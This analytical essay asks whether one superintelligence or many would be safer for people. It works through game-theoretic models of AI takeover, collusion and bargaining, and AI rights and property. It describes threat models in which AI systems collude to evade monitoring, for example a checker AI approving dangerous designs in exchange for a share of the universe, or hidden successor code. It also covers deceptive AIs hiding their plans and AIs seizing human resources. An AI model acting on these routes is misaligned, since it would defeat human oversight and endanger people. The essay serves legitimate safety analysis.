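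The conjecture is plausible, but the example assumes that a takeover always succeeds, and rivals might well prevent one. Suppose the attack itself doesn't reduce the AI's payoff, but it can fail, and a failed attacker gets shut down. The AI should then cooperate unless its chance of success is above about 51 per cent. Nineteen alert rivals might keep its chance below that. But rivals can also weaken the reason to cooperate. If they raise the AI's chance of being shut down or replaced to 10 per cent per step, cooperation is worth only about 9 units, and even a one-in-ten chance of seizing power looks attractive.

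The "battle royale" argument builds on that impatience. If unaligned AIs each aim to use all the world's resources for different ends, each is a mortal threat to the others and to people. An AI grows stronger as it waits, but it also faces more rivals. If its chance of defeating humanity is P, and N equally strong AIs would then fight over what was left, its overall chance of winning is roughly P/N.

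Suppose P starts at 1 per cent and doubles every year, while N starts at one and grows by half. After six years P is 64 per cent, there are about 11 contenders, and the overall chance has risen to between 5 and 6 per cent, so the AI does better to wait. If instead P grows by half each year and N doubles, the overall chance falls steadily from its initial 1 per cent, so the AI does better to attack at once, however poor the odds. If a hundred AIs each made an independent attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63 per cent.

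This argument does not clearly favour fewer systems, though. Most of those early attacks would fail, and people would learn from them that the danger was real while they could still tighten security or stop building. Rival AIs would have reasons to inform on each other. A single unaligned system could wait until it was sure of winning, so people might get no warning. The argument also depends on the AIs wanting everything and being unable to strike a deal. Systems that could divide the world between them would have much less reason to rush.

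### War, threats and access for everyone

Solving alignment would not remove every danger from competition. In the August blog post *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, Dickens (2026) considers a world in which everyone has a superintelligence that works for them. If attacking is easier than defending, one person with bad intentions could do catastrophic damage. The systems might also harm people deliberately while dealing with each other. Dickens lists war, retribution, and threats of torture that an agent carries out so that others will give in next time.

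These threats are perhaps the most distinctive risk of having many systems, because a system without rivals would have nobody to threaten. They could be even worse if some of the systems are aligned, since threatening people gives a rival leverage only over an AI that cares about them. Nobody knows how often superintelligences would make such threats, and they might be clever enough to settle their disputes in other ways. But some of the outcomes on Dickens's list could be worse than extinction, so even a small probability of them matters.

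Dickens sketches a gradual way to spread AI safely. Everyone would get a modest AI assistant. Developers would then build a slightly better AI, still too weak to defeat all the old ones together, give it to everyone, and repeat. A developer who kept the new AI to themselves would risk a fight with the rest of the world, which they would lose. Dickens gives this plan perhaps a 1 to 10 per cent chance of solving the problem that whoever builds the best AI may not want to share it.

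It would also need a binding international agreement, monitoring of AI chips, and a way to shut down data centres if somebody cheated. A worldwide pause, which Dickens would prefer, would need much the same measures. Even if the arrangement worked, it would mainly protect those who had an AI of their own, and Dickens points out that factory-farmed chickens would not have one.

### Handing over to one trusted AI

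A single system could also bring benefits beyond avoiding these dangers. In October 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander, who had criticised OpenAI's founders on Slate Star Codex in 2015, published *Against Against Handover*. According to Parekh, Alexander distinguishes "handoverism" from "successionism", the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the earth even at humans' expense. Handoverism puts human interests first but holds that aligned AIs in control may serve them best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible and describes five versions of it.

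In the boldest version, called "God", Alexander asked why, if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, they shouldn't just tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". This version became the centre of a public argument in November after the science writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quoted it in *Handing over humanity*.

If the premise is true, the AI would be a benevolent version of Bostrom's singleton. It could end arms races and wars, and study a new technology for a century before using it. It could also stop anyone from building a dangerous successor, which a world with many systems has no reliable way to do.

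That last power matters a great deal over time. Suppose a world of many systems faces a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe every year because new systems keep arriving, while a single system carries a one-time risk of 10 per cent. By the sixth year, the total risk is greater with many systems, and after 50 years it reaches 64 per cent. Someone who cares about the long run could therefore accept a fairly high risk from a single system, provided that risk really occurred only once. But it might recur, because an AI could change over centuries of rule, and any people who controlled it would eventually be replaced by others.

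Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, supports a handover only in the sense of thinking that every other plan is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence at all. If that is right, a world of many systems would be temporary, and people would do better to choose their ruler than to wait and see who won.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wants people to keep control instead. According to Mowshowitz, Barak proposes monitoring to help keep aligned AIs ahead of misaligned ones, and the misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. This would allow many systems, provided the strongest were trustworthy. Barak thinks the current path will not achieve this. It would require a limit on the speed of AI progress, which he does not know how to set or enforce.

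Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the laboratories supports some form of handover, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside the laboratories. This is one writer's impression after a few weeks in San Francisco, so the number shouldn't carry much weight. Williams (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that support for handover is mainstream in the effective altruism movement and extremely unpopular with the public. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied in late November that he or the company supports it. Williams thinks Amodei's own writing, and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders, suggest otherwise.

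### One chance, and one set of keys

The weak point of Alexander's argument is that people must first satisfy themselves that the AI is benevolent. Teslo asks how anyone could ever establish this. A deceptive system would behave just as well as an aligned one until it was in charge, and by then it would be too late to try again. Saklakov adds that checking whether a complex AI would gain by seizing power may take more computation than anyone could carry out.

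If 20 systems each have a 2 per cent chance of ruining everything, the total risk is 33 per cent, so a single system is the better choice as long as its own risk is below that. A builder who is good at alignment should easily achieve a risk that low. But if a typical system has only a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, a single all-powerful system goes wrong nine times in ten. If builders became so good that each system carried a risk of only 0.1 per cent, the total for 20 systems would be just 2 per cent, and the choice would matter much less.

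A single builder's main advantage is time, but an agreement between several builders might provide that too. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario from July 2026, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, one of the plan's principles is that several companies in several countries should reach comparable levels, so that no project builds an overwhelming lead. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal under which neither country would have to fear that the other was cutting corners. Teslo nevertheless calls *AI 2040* the most concrete account of a handover. A person can want several builders now and one or a few trusted AIs later.

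Even a well-made system gives its makers absolute power if it obeys them, and Hibbard worried about the temptations of such power. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States, and Dickens writes that after superintelligence people will have civil liberties only if whoever controls it allows them. If the system obeys nobody, no tyrant can use it, but people lose the ability to change course. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026), an attack on this vision of the future, makes the same protest in its subtitle, "No man is a singleton".

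The danger of a race also depends on what the teams expect the winner to get. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, enmity measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. If companies expect many systems to share the world, coming second costs them some profit. If they expect one system to rule it, they could lose everything by coming second, and they will behave as if enmity were close to 1. With two teams of unknown skill and µ at 1, the risk of disaster is zero when enmity is a half or less, and 50 per cent when enmity is 1. So the more widely people believe that a single AI will end up in charge, the more dangerous it is for several groups to compete to build it.

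## The case that the number makes no difference because the systems would act together

The arguments for many systems and for few both rest on the assumption that several superintelligences would remain separate agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects them to act as one. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* describes a world shared by humanity and 20 superintelligences with different goals. He writes that the "natural and obvious equilibrium" is for the 20 to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

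If that is right, people gain nothing from having 20 misaligned systems instead of one, and they can't protect themselves by playing the systems off against each other. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the hope behind that strategy. The systems' goals probably conflict with each other as well as with human goals, so developers might put the systems in situations where each gains by betraying the rest. Yudkowsky thinks this stops working once the systems are clever enough to reason about each other's code.

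In his example, one AI designs microscopic machines and secretly wants only staples, while another checks the designs for danger and secretly wants only paperclips. The designer doesn't know what the checker wants, but it can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets a dangerous design through. A checker that can verify this commitment, by examining how the designer works, has a good reason to approve the design. The human engineers can't verify such commitments, so they can't join the deal or detect it. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its plans. The checker can see, but the engineers can't, that this new system would divide the universe between the two AIs.

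In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that makes their wider case against building superintelligence. Their pessimism does not depend on there being only one system. But several systems would act as one only if they gained from a deal and could trust each other to keep it. The deal would be bad for people only if none of the systems had much reason to include them.

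### Why a deal beats a war

Suppose two equally strong superintelligences could fight for control of the world, and the war would destroy 40 per cent of the world's resources. Each would have an even chance of winning the remaining 60 per cent, so each could expect 30 per cent on average. Both would do better by agreeing to any split that gave each more than 30 per cent, such as an equal split, which would give each 50 per cent.

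The systems need not be equally strong for a deal to benefit both. Suppose a war would destroy 40 per cent of the resources, and one system has an 80 per cent chance of winning the rest. On average, war would give that system 48 per cent of the original resources and its rival 12 per cent, so each should accept any deal that gives it more than that. Whatever the odds, a deal lets them share the 40 per cent that a war would destroy.

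In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) proved a general version of this for states. If the first side would win a war with probability p, and the two sides would lose a and b by fighting, then both prefer any settlement that gives the first side a share between p − a and p + b to war. Fearon assumed that the sides know there is some true probability of victory, that they do not enjoy gambling, and that they can divide what they are fighting over.

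Superintelligences might not meet the last two conditions. A system might care only about whether it controls everything, and place no value on controlling half the world. But two such systems could toss a coin for the whole world rather than fight. Each would keep its even chance of winning, and the winner would get 100 per cent of the resources instead of 60. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts between families. Powell (2006) also found that a bargain is still possible when the prize is indivisible.

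People might try to block a deal by building two systems with exactly opposite goals, one to maximize the number of paperclips and one to minimize it. The second would accept the destruction of resources, so no deal would suit both. But this would require much more control over a system's final goals than developers have. If the goals were any less opposed, both systems would almost always prefer a coin toss for control of the world to having people switch them both off.

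### Promises written in code

A deal that benefits both sides can still collapse if each would do even better by breaking it. Suppose the two systems have agreed to divide the world equally, and each must decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep the deal or launch a surprise attack. The entries show the percentage of the world's resources each system can expect.

| | Second system keeps the deal | Second system attacks |
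|---|---|---|
| First system keeps the deal | 50 each | First 10, second 80 |
| First system attacks | First 80, second 10 | 30 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the second system keeps the deal, the first gets 80 by attacking and 50 by keeping it. If the second attacks, the first gets 30 by attacking too and 10 by keeping the deal. The first system gets more by attacking in both cases, and the second reasons the same way. So both attack and get 30, although each would have got 50 if both had kept the deal.

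People usually escape such traps through courts, or because they expect to meet again. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that players who can read each other's code need neither. Each player submits a computer program that chooses its move, and each program can read the other's text. Suppose both players submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, keep the deal. Otherwise, attack." The texts match, so both keep the deal and get 50. If one player submits anything else, the other's program attacks, and the player who switched gets 30 at best. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing only its own program.

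Tennenholtz extended the result to any number of players. Each player submits the same program, which contains everyone's part in the agreement and a punishment for each possible defector. The players can then sustain any achievable outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure if all the others combined against it. In Yudkowsky's example, the 20 systems could sign a treaty that needs no world government to enforce it, because 19 of them would automatically punish the twentieth for breaking it.

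The theorem shows that cooperation is possible between such players, but doesn't guarantee it. Two programs that always attack are also in equilibrium, because neither player gains if it alone becomes peaceful. The systems would still have to agree on one of many possible treaties, which favour different systems.

Requiring identical text is also fragile, since two programs with the same purpose would attack each other if they differed by a single comma. A later approach has each program simulate the other and copy its choice. To stop the two from simulating each other forever, each program cooperates without simulating in a small fraction of cases, say one in a hundred. An opponent that always attacks it then gets about 30.5 on average, still far below 50. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* found that programs of this kind can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's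 can unless they share a source of randomness, such as a coin toss they can all see.

A modern AI system is much harder to read than any of these programs. Its behaviour depends on an enormous array of numbers that training produced, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what it will do. Yudkowsky stresses this himself when he argues that people can't check whether an AI is plotting against them. The deal therefore requires superintelligences to be very good at something human researchers can't do reliably. They might be, but the system they were inspecting would be as clever as they are and might have reasons to hide its plans.

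Even if the systems could read each other's code perfectly, one might lie about which code it is running, as *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) points out. It might also keep an undeclared copy in another data centre. The systems could avoid some of this by jointly building a new superintelligence to carry out the deal, as in Yudkowsky's simpler example, because both sides could inspect it before switching it on. They would still have to transfer their factories and weapons to it, and whichever side transferred last could cheat. Handing over a hundredth at a time would reduce the gain from cheating at each step. These are ordinary problems of disarmament, and superintelligences might handle them much better than governments do, but nobody has shown that they could.

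### Two goals become one

Several systems would act most like a single agent if they merged their goals. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* describes an ideal version in which the systems read each other's code, negotiate, and adopt one shared utility function, a formula that scores every possible future. The simplest formula is a weighted sum of the systems' individual scores. If one system valued paperclips and the other valued staples, the merged system would maximise wC + (1 − w)S, where C is the number of paperclips, S is the number of staples, and w is a weight between 0 and 1.

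Suppose one system wants paperclips, another wants staples, and the world has two regions. The first region can produce three units of paperclips or one of staples, and the second can produce one of paperclips or three of staples. If the systems fight a war with even odds that destroys 40 per cent of everything, each can expect 1.2 units of what it wants. If they split each region in half, each gets 2 units. If they merge into one system that gives the two goals equal weight, it makes only paperclips in the first region and only staples in the second, which yields 3 units of each.

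Two separate systems could also get 3 units each if each took the region that suits it better. But a merger leaves no separate partner that might later break the agreement. Bostrom would call the merged system a singleton.

Fair weights are hard to set. If each goal is weighted by its system's chance of winning a war, and the paperclip system's chance is 80 per cent, paperclips get a weight of 0.8 and staples get 0.2. The merged system would then use both regions for paperclips, because even in the second region one unit of paperclips counts for 0.8 and three units of staples count for only 0.6. The staple system would get nothing, although fighting would have given it about half a unit on average, so it should insist on a guaranteed minimum or a different formula. A superintelligence would surely notice this problem, but the example shows that systems willing to merge their goals could still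 disagree about the terms.

*Cooperation with and between AGIs* also argues that an explicit formula probably wouldn't fully describe an advanced AI's values. Human values don't take that form, and the values of AI systems that learned from human writing may not either. Systems with vague or conflicting aims could still sign treaties, as countries do, but would find it harder to become one agent.

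### When clever rivals fight anyway

If deals are always better than war, it is puzzling that wars happen at all. Fearon argues that rational leaders can know a better settlement exists and still fail to reach it, mainly for two reasons.

One is secrecy. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and each can get a better deal by exaggerating. In the war that destroys 40 per cent of resources, each of two equal systems will accept an equal split unless it believes it has more than an 83 per cent chance of winning. In a war that destroys only 5 per cent, each will reject that split if it puts its chances above 53 per cent, so a little overconfidence is enough to start a war. Weapons that let a system win quickly and with little damage, such as a cyberattack that leaves the power stations intact, would therefore make peace more fragile.

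Reading each other's code wouldn't solve the problem of secrecy, because a system that had found a hole in its rival's defences couldn't prove it without telling the rival what to repair. They might get round this by building a neutral program that examined both sides, announced the odds and then deleted itself, but they would have to trust that program with all their secrets.

Fearon's other explanation is that a side may be unable to commit to keeping a promise. Suppose the two systems are equal today, but the first expects to have a 90 per cent chance of winning next year. The second can expect 30 per cent of the world from fighting now and only 6 per cent from fighting later. Both would prefer a permanent division of 60 to 40 to a war today. But next year the first system would have good reason to demand more, so the second does better to attack now. Powell found that large, rapid shifts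 in power can make bargains break down in this way. The balance of power between superintelligences that redesigned themselves every few weeks might shift faster than it ever has between states.

Tennenholtz's programs would solve this problem if the stronger system could write its promise into its own code and that of all its successors. So the claim that superintelligences would act together depends heavily on how well they can inspect each other, and very little is known about that. They would probably be better at it than people are at inspecting AIs or foreign governments, but it is much less certain that they would be good enough to risk their existence on what they found.

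These obstacles help people only if the systems then compete peacefully, and perhaps seek human support. Otherwise the obstacles lead to the war between AIs that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein feared.

### Conspiracies that need everyone

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can design AI systems in ways that prevent collusion. His idea is to get trustworthy answers from untrustworthy systems by having them check each other. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he says the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him around 1990 to publish this idea.

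According to Drexler, collusion is easiest when there are few participants, when a partial conspiracy is enough, and when the systems are similar and can communicate freely. It is also easier when they deal with each other repeatedly, can observe each other's actions, and all know that these conditions hold. Drexler proposes reversing all these conditions. Some systems would compete to propose plans, while others, with different training and opposed objectives, would compete to find faults in those plans. People would choose between the plans, and specialised systems would carry them out in small steps while others monitored them. Information would pass only through a few limited channels.

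In such a scheme, any one honest critic can expose a conspiracy. If each of 20 systems independently has a 90 per cent chance of joining, the chance that all 20 join is about 12 per cent. With 50 systems, it is about half a per cent. Adding systems therefore makes people safer, the reverse of the weakest-link calculation, in which one dangerous system was enough to cause disaster.

But if the conspiracy needs only half the systems, 20 systems that each have the same 90 per cent chance of joining will almost certainly succeed. And if all 20 are so alike that they always make the same decision, they will all join 90 per cent of the time, however many critics people add. A system that informs on the others also needs to expect something better than being switched off with them.

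Tennenholtz's result creates another problem for Drexler, who suggests giving each system a series of separate tasks with no memory of earlier ones. This prevents the usual kind of collusion, where partners build trust over time, but program equilibrium works in a single encounter. To stop it, people would have to keep the systems from learning too much about each other's workings. That may be possible for systems that only answer questions inside a closed network, but it would be much harder for copies of widely available models, each of which may have as much information about its partner's workings as about its own.

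Drexler and Yudkowsky are partly discussing different situations. Drexler's systems are components of an organisation that people have designed, each with a narrow job and limited information. Yudkowsky's 20 superintelligences can already act freely in the world. Drexler makes a good case that collusion is avoidable among the systems he describes. His proposal is much less reassuring about a dozen systems that rival companies and armies build separately and connect to the internet, because nobody would control how they all communicate. Present AI agents sometimes collude even though their abilities are nowhere near superhuman.

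### What people bring to the table

A coalition of superintelligences could also have reason to bargain with people. Suppose it would have a 99 per cent chance of defeating humanity in a war that destroyed 5 per cent of the world's resources. If they fought, people could expect to end up with about 1 per cent of the resources and the coalition with about 94 per cent. Both should therefore prefer a peaceful split that gives people, say, 3 per cent. If the coalition later spread through the solar system, even a thousandth of its resources would be far more than humanity uses today.

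People's weakness undermines this bargain. If they have no chance of winning and the coalition could defeat them with almost no losses, it has little to gain by offering them anything. Even a generous early offer would face Fearon's problem of broken promises, because the coalition would grow stronger every year and people could not punish it for changing its mind. People also could not easily prove that they would keep their own side of the bargain. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an essay on the institute's overall case, points out that people could threaten a superintelligence by building a second one with different goals.

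A common reply is that people could still trade with superintelligences. Economists have known since David Ricardo that a country can gain by trading with one that is worse at producing everything, because each can specialise in what it does relatively well. This argument assumes that the stronger partner can't or won't take the other's resources. MIRI answers that the argument fails when one partner can gain more by overpowering the other than by trading with it. People didn't keep trading with horses after the invention of the automobile. If the land and energy that support one worker could instead run machines that do ten times the work, a superintelligence gains more by taking the land.

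That assumption may hold as long as AI systems depend on human property and labour, since working within human laws and markets might then serve a system better than fighting.

A reader of the LessWrong post about allied AIs offered the analogy of a developing country whose leader tries to play two rival industrial nations against each other. The nations understand each other far better than the leader understands either of them, and they see through the scheme. History contains some examples of this, but Siam, now Thailand, was an exception. It lay between British Burma and French Indochina, and in 1896 Britain and France agreed to keep their troops out of its central region. Siam lost a good deal of territory but kept its independence, partly because both powers found a buffer useful. Two superintelligences that could verify each other's promises would have little need for one.

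### The premise about motives

Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends less on the systems acting together than on the premise that no member of the coalition values people or needs anything from them. If this premise is true, people are in great danger even if the systems never agree on anything. Twenty feuding superintelligences would each want land, energy and computers, and none would have a reason to leave people their share.

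If the premise is false, a deal could be good for people. An aligned system with a twentieth of the power could refuse to join unless the deal kept people safe. The other 19 might agree readily, since they would lose far less by leaving people the earth than by fighting a war. The deal would then bind all 20 systems to protect people, even though only one of them cared about people.

The number of systems would matter again in that case. If each system had a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the figure Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one of 20 independent systems was aligned. The chance would be lower if similar training gave the systems similar goals.

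An aligned system also has to be strong enough to stop the others from excluding it. Suppose three equally powerful systems, one of them aligned, could each have a third of the world's resources, but the other two could attack the aligned one with a 90 per cent chance of success. If the war destroyed 40 per cent of the resources, each attacker could expect only 27 per cent of the original total, so both would do better to accept a third each. If it destroyed 10 per cent, each could expect about 40 per cent, and they would attack. An aligned system that the others could remove without destroying much would be about as vulnerable as people.

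## The case that the rules between systems matter more than their number

A bargain between superintelligences could protect people if its terms covered them too. The fourth group of writers starts from that possibility and thinks people's safety depends mostly on the institutions that AI systems operate under, such as law, property, contracts and social norms. Good institutions might protect people even from systems that don't care about them.

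The economist Robin Hanson has argued along these lines since 1994. In his 2009 blog post *Prefer Law to Values*, he said that experts at a workshop, who mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, had overlooked the larger issue. People choosing a country to retire to want low prices and little risk of robbery, and don't usually study surveys of the inhabitants' values. People living among far more capable robots would be in a similar position. They would have few skills to sell, but could live comfortably on their savings if the robots respected their property. Hanson thought the robots would do so if they applied the same law to people as to each other.

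### Why robbers fear being next

Hanson gave the reasoning a day later in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. In any society, most people could join forces to rob or kill some smaller group. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but blond people might be the victims next week, and nobody knows where the killing would stop. Organising such an attack also takes a lot of resources, and victims with friends and business partners throughout society would hear of it early. Hanson therefore wanted people and machines to share workplaces, markets and courts.

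The more people own, the stronger the fear of being next has to be to protect them. Suppose people own a share *h* of the world's property, and AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each AI's wealth grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *h*), but suppose each also now has a probability *p* of losing everything in a later round. The seizure then raises an AI's expected wealth only if *p* is smaller than *h*. AIs should therefore accept a 39 per cent risk of later ruin to seize 40 per cent of the world's property, but a 2 per cent risk is enough to deter them from seizing 1 per cent. So people would be safest once AIs had grown so rich that human property hardly mattered to them, and in most danger before that.

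*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on LessWrong, asks which of the forces that keep law stable would still work among AIs. Two of them probably would. The first is that conspirators need a majority of the power on their side, and anyone they approach can report them. The second is that they have to worry about later rounds. But people may also refrain from robbing the elderly because they are fond of them or because they copy what others do, and AIs might have neither motive. That makes human history weaker evidence for Hanson's argument than it first appears. An Econlib review (2016) of his book *The Age of Em* called a later version of the argument "much weaker than it looks".

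Even if Hanson is right, values still matter. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, notes that people would gain far more from an economy devoted to pleasing them than from one that merely traded with them. The law Hanson relies on is a fallback for people who can't be sure of getting the first kind.

### A game in which both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, reach a similar conclusion through game theory. Peter Salib is a law professor, and Simon Goldstein is the philosopher who also wrote about critical mass. They start from present law, under which an AI is its owner's property. A company that owns a misaligned AI will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI will want to prevent that. Each side can either attack, meaning try to disable the other permanently, or leave the other alone.

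| | No enforceable rights | Contract and property rights |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | 3 each per trade, eventually over 5,000 each |

Without rights, this is another prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000. The threat of legal punishment doesn't help, because the AI already expects people to switch it off.

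A right not to be switched off might not help either. Suppose people could gain 5,000 by exploiting an AI that didn't fight back, and gave up 1,500 of it to treat the AI better. The AI would get 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by rebelling, so it would obey. People would keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if exploitation were worth only 3,999, no concession would work, because the AI would need at least 1,000 and people would have less than 3,000 left. The AI might also doubt that people would keep honouring a right that required them to give up so much.

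Contracts make both sides richer, so both have a reason to keep them. Humanity and the AIs couldn't rely on a peace treaty, because there might be no court left to punish whoever broke it. But a court could enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. Suppose each trade earns each side 3 points, and a surprise attack could win 5,000. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than it could have won by attacking. For this to work, AIs must be able to own what they earn and sue anyone who damages them.

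Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and write that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. This is too optimistic, because if each trade is worth 0.06 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth no more than 5,000 in total. An AI that discounted the future by 20 per cent a year would keep the peace if it made several trades a day, but not if it made one a month.

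Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium after people grant the rights, because neither side wants to stay peaceful while the other attacks. If trade is worth 6,000 to the AI in total, it should attack whenever it thinks people are more than 50 per cent likely to attack. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to 83 per cent. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant rights early, while AIs are still weak and people give something up by granting them, so that AIs have reason to believe the grant is sincere.

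They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but they come from groups that couldn't easily replace one another.

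Salib and Goldstein's game also treats all AIs as a single player, so it can't show whether many are safer than one. If trade with people is worth 10,000 to the AIs as a whole and ten AIs share it equally, each can expect 1,000. Any AI that could gain 5,000 by seizing everything would then do better to attack. The other nine would lose 9,000 between them, so they would have good reason to stop it. Ten AIs would therefore have to police each other to keep a peace that a single AI might keep out of self-interest alone.

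### An AI that nobody can punish

Salib and Goldstein designed their proposal for AIs of moderate power, which might lose a war with humanity. If the first candidates for rights could reliably defeat humanity while losing little, they write, "We are dead either way." The economist Thompson (2026) is more hopeful in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. Thompson assumes a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc, which people own, to make paperclips. Thompson then takes away people's protections one at a time.

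In the first step, people can still punish theft. If they would lose less from punishing the AI than from the theft, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc instead, but it steals the zinc if punishment would lose them more.

In the second, nobody can punish the AI, but equally strong rivals control the neighbouring areas and people can move there. The AI can take everything, after which many people leave, or it can "skim", taking little enough that they stay. Let *S* be the gain from taking everything once, *T* the yearly gain from skimming, and *s* the yearly gain after people have left. Let δ be the value the AI places on a gain next year, as a fraction of the value it places on the same gain now. The AI gains at least as much by skimming if δ(*S* − *s*) is at least *S* − *T*. If *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 10, the AI skims as long as δ is at least 0.78.

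In the third step, people have nowhere to go, because there is only one AI or the rivals collude. The AI still has a reason not to take everything, since people who have lost everything will produce less next year. It therefore taxes them like a "rational autocrat", under the same condition as before. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan. He warns that training AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers recommend for safety, could make a powerful one more likely to steal.

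In the last step, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. An AI that wants more must pay in advance, much as some traders in precolonial west central Africa dealt with bandits on credit. If trade is worth 50 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 30, it will pay as long as it values later delivery at least 60 per cent as much as immediate delivery.

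Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three failures at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But this holds only if the AI needs people to produce things. Suppose that, after taking everything, it could put robots on the land and earn 40 a year, instead of the 10 it would get from impoverished people. It would gain 100 at once and then 40 a year, compared with 30 a year from taxing people, so stealing would be better however patient it was. Even when the argument works, people might not have a good life. Thompson accepts that the autocrat might be a slave-owner who fed and educated people only because they then produced more.

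In Thompson's model, several such AIs could be better or worse for people than one. Competition might help people by forcing the local AI to skim 20 a year instead of 30. But it would also make skimming less attractive relative to theft, so the AI would hold back from stealing only if it valued next year's gains at 89 per cent or more of this year's. If there were many AIs and none had a secure claim to people's output, each might grab what it could before the others did.

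Rival rulers have also agreed not to compete for the people under them. Russian peasants once escaped harsh landlords by running away to others who wanted workers. The law code of 1649 removed the time limit on recovering runaways and penalised landlords who took them in.

### Systems that have never had to share a world

Rules work only if the systems can follow them. Researchers in cooperative AI, who study how AI systems and people can work together, doubt that current training prepares the systems to do this. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* argues that the problem comes from training and testing AI in a world that doesn't react to it.

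In the standard mathematics of learning by trial and error, the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken, not on the system's general way of behaving, which researchers call its policy. This is reasonable for a maze but not for a market, where other people and AIs notice the system's policy and change their own behaviour, so the probabilities it learned stop being accurate. The paper calls the loss of performance the "train-test-deploy gap". A more capable system may lose more performance this way, because exploiting a pattern aggressively gives others a stronger reason to break it.

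The paper describes a hypothetical San Francisco in 2027 where AI booking agents reserve more restaurant tables than their users need. If each agent books three tables and keeps one, a restaurant with 50 tables learns to accept 150 bookings, because only 50 parties will arrive. If the agents then switch to booking two tables and keeping one, 75 parties arrive and 25 of them have no table, even though every system responded sensibly to past data.

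The paper doesn't test a superintelligence, which might work out how others would respond without having practised with them. Its real examples are more modest, but they show that systems that look harmless can do damage together. For instance, pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices high without communicating. This also shows why "cooperative" is an ambiguous goal, since the sellers' algorithms cooperate at the buyers' expense. The paper uses the word to describe how a whole society arrives at beneficial arrangements, which can include competition. It recommends that developers test systems against opponents that adapt, and design institutions along with the systems.

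*Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, makes a more concrete proposal. The researchers think general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents with complementary skills, even though no single agent has it. Checking each agent separately could miss what the network can do. They propose running such agents inside closed or partly closed "sandbox economies", where market rules govern transactions, auditors can trace what happened from records, and agents build up reputations. This seems sensible for agents whose operators can still shut the sandbox down. It offers much less protection against rival superintelligences outside any sandbox, because somebody would first have to make them enter one.

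### Who would enforce the rules

Once AIs are stronger than the police, human courts can't enforce contracts against them, and people need another way to deter an attack. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which might hurt AIs badly but people only modestly. In their first game, an AI gets 3,000 by leaving people alone. If the system destroyed 60 per cent of what an attacker would win, the AI would get only 2,000 by attacking. But a superintelligence would presumably try to disable the system first.

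The AIs might instead enforce the rules on each other, perhaps through Tennenholtz's self-punishing programs. That could work very well between AIs, but people would then depend on the AIs wanting the rules to cover people too. The usual reason to expect this is that people would be useful to trade with.

Trade might protect people for a while even if AIs became better at every job. Salib and Goldstein argue that this depends on what AIs are short of. An AI short of chips gains by hiring people to maintain its servers, because people don't need chips to live. An AI short of energy might gain more by taking the energy that keeps people alive. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails in the long run if human labour loses its value, since people can sell their other resources only once.

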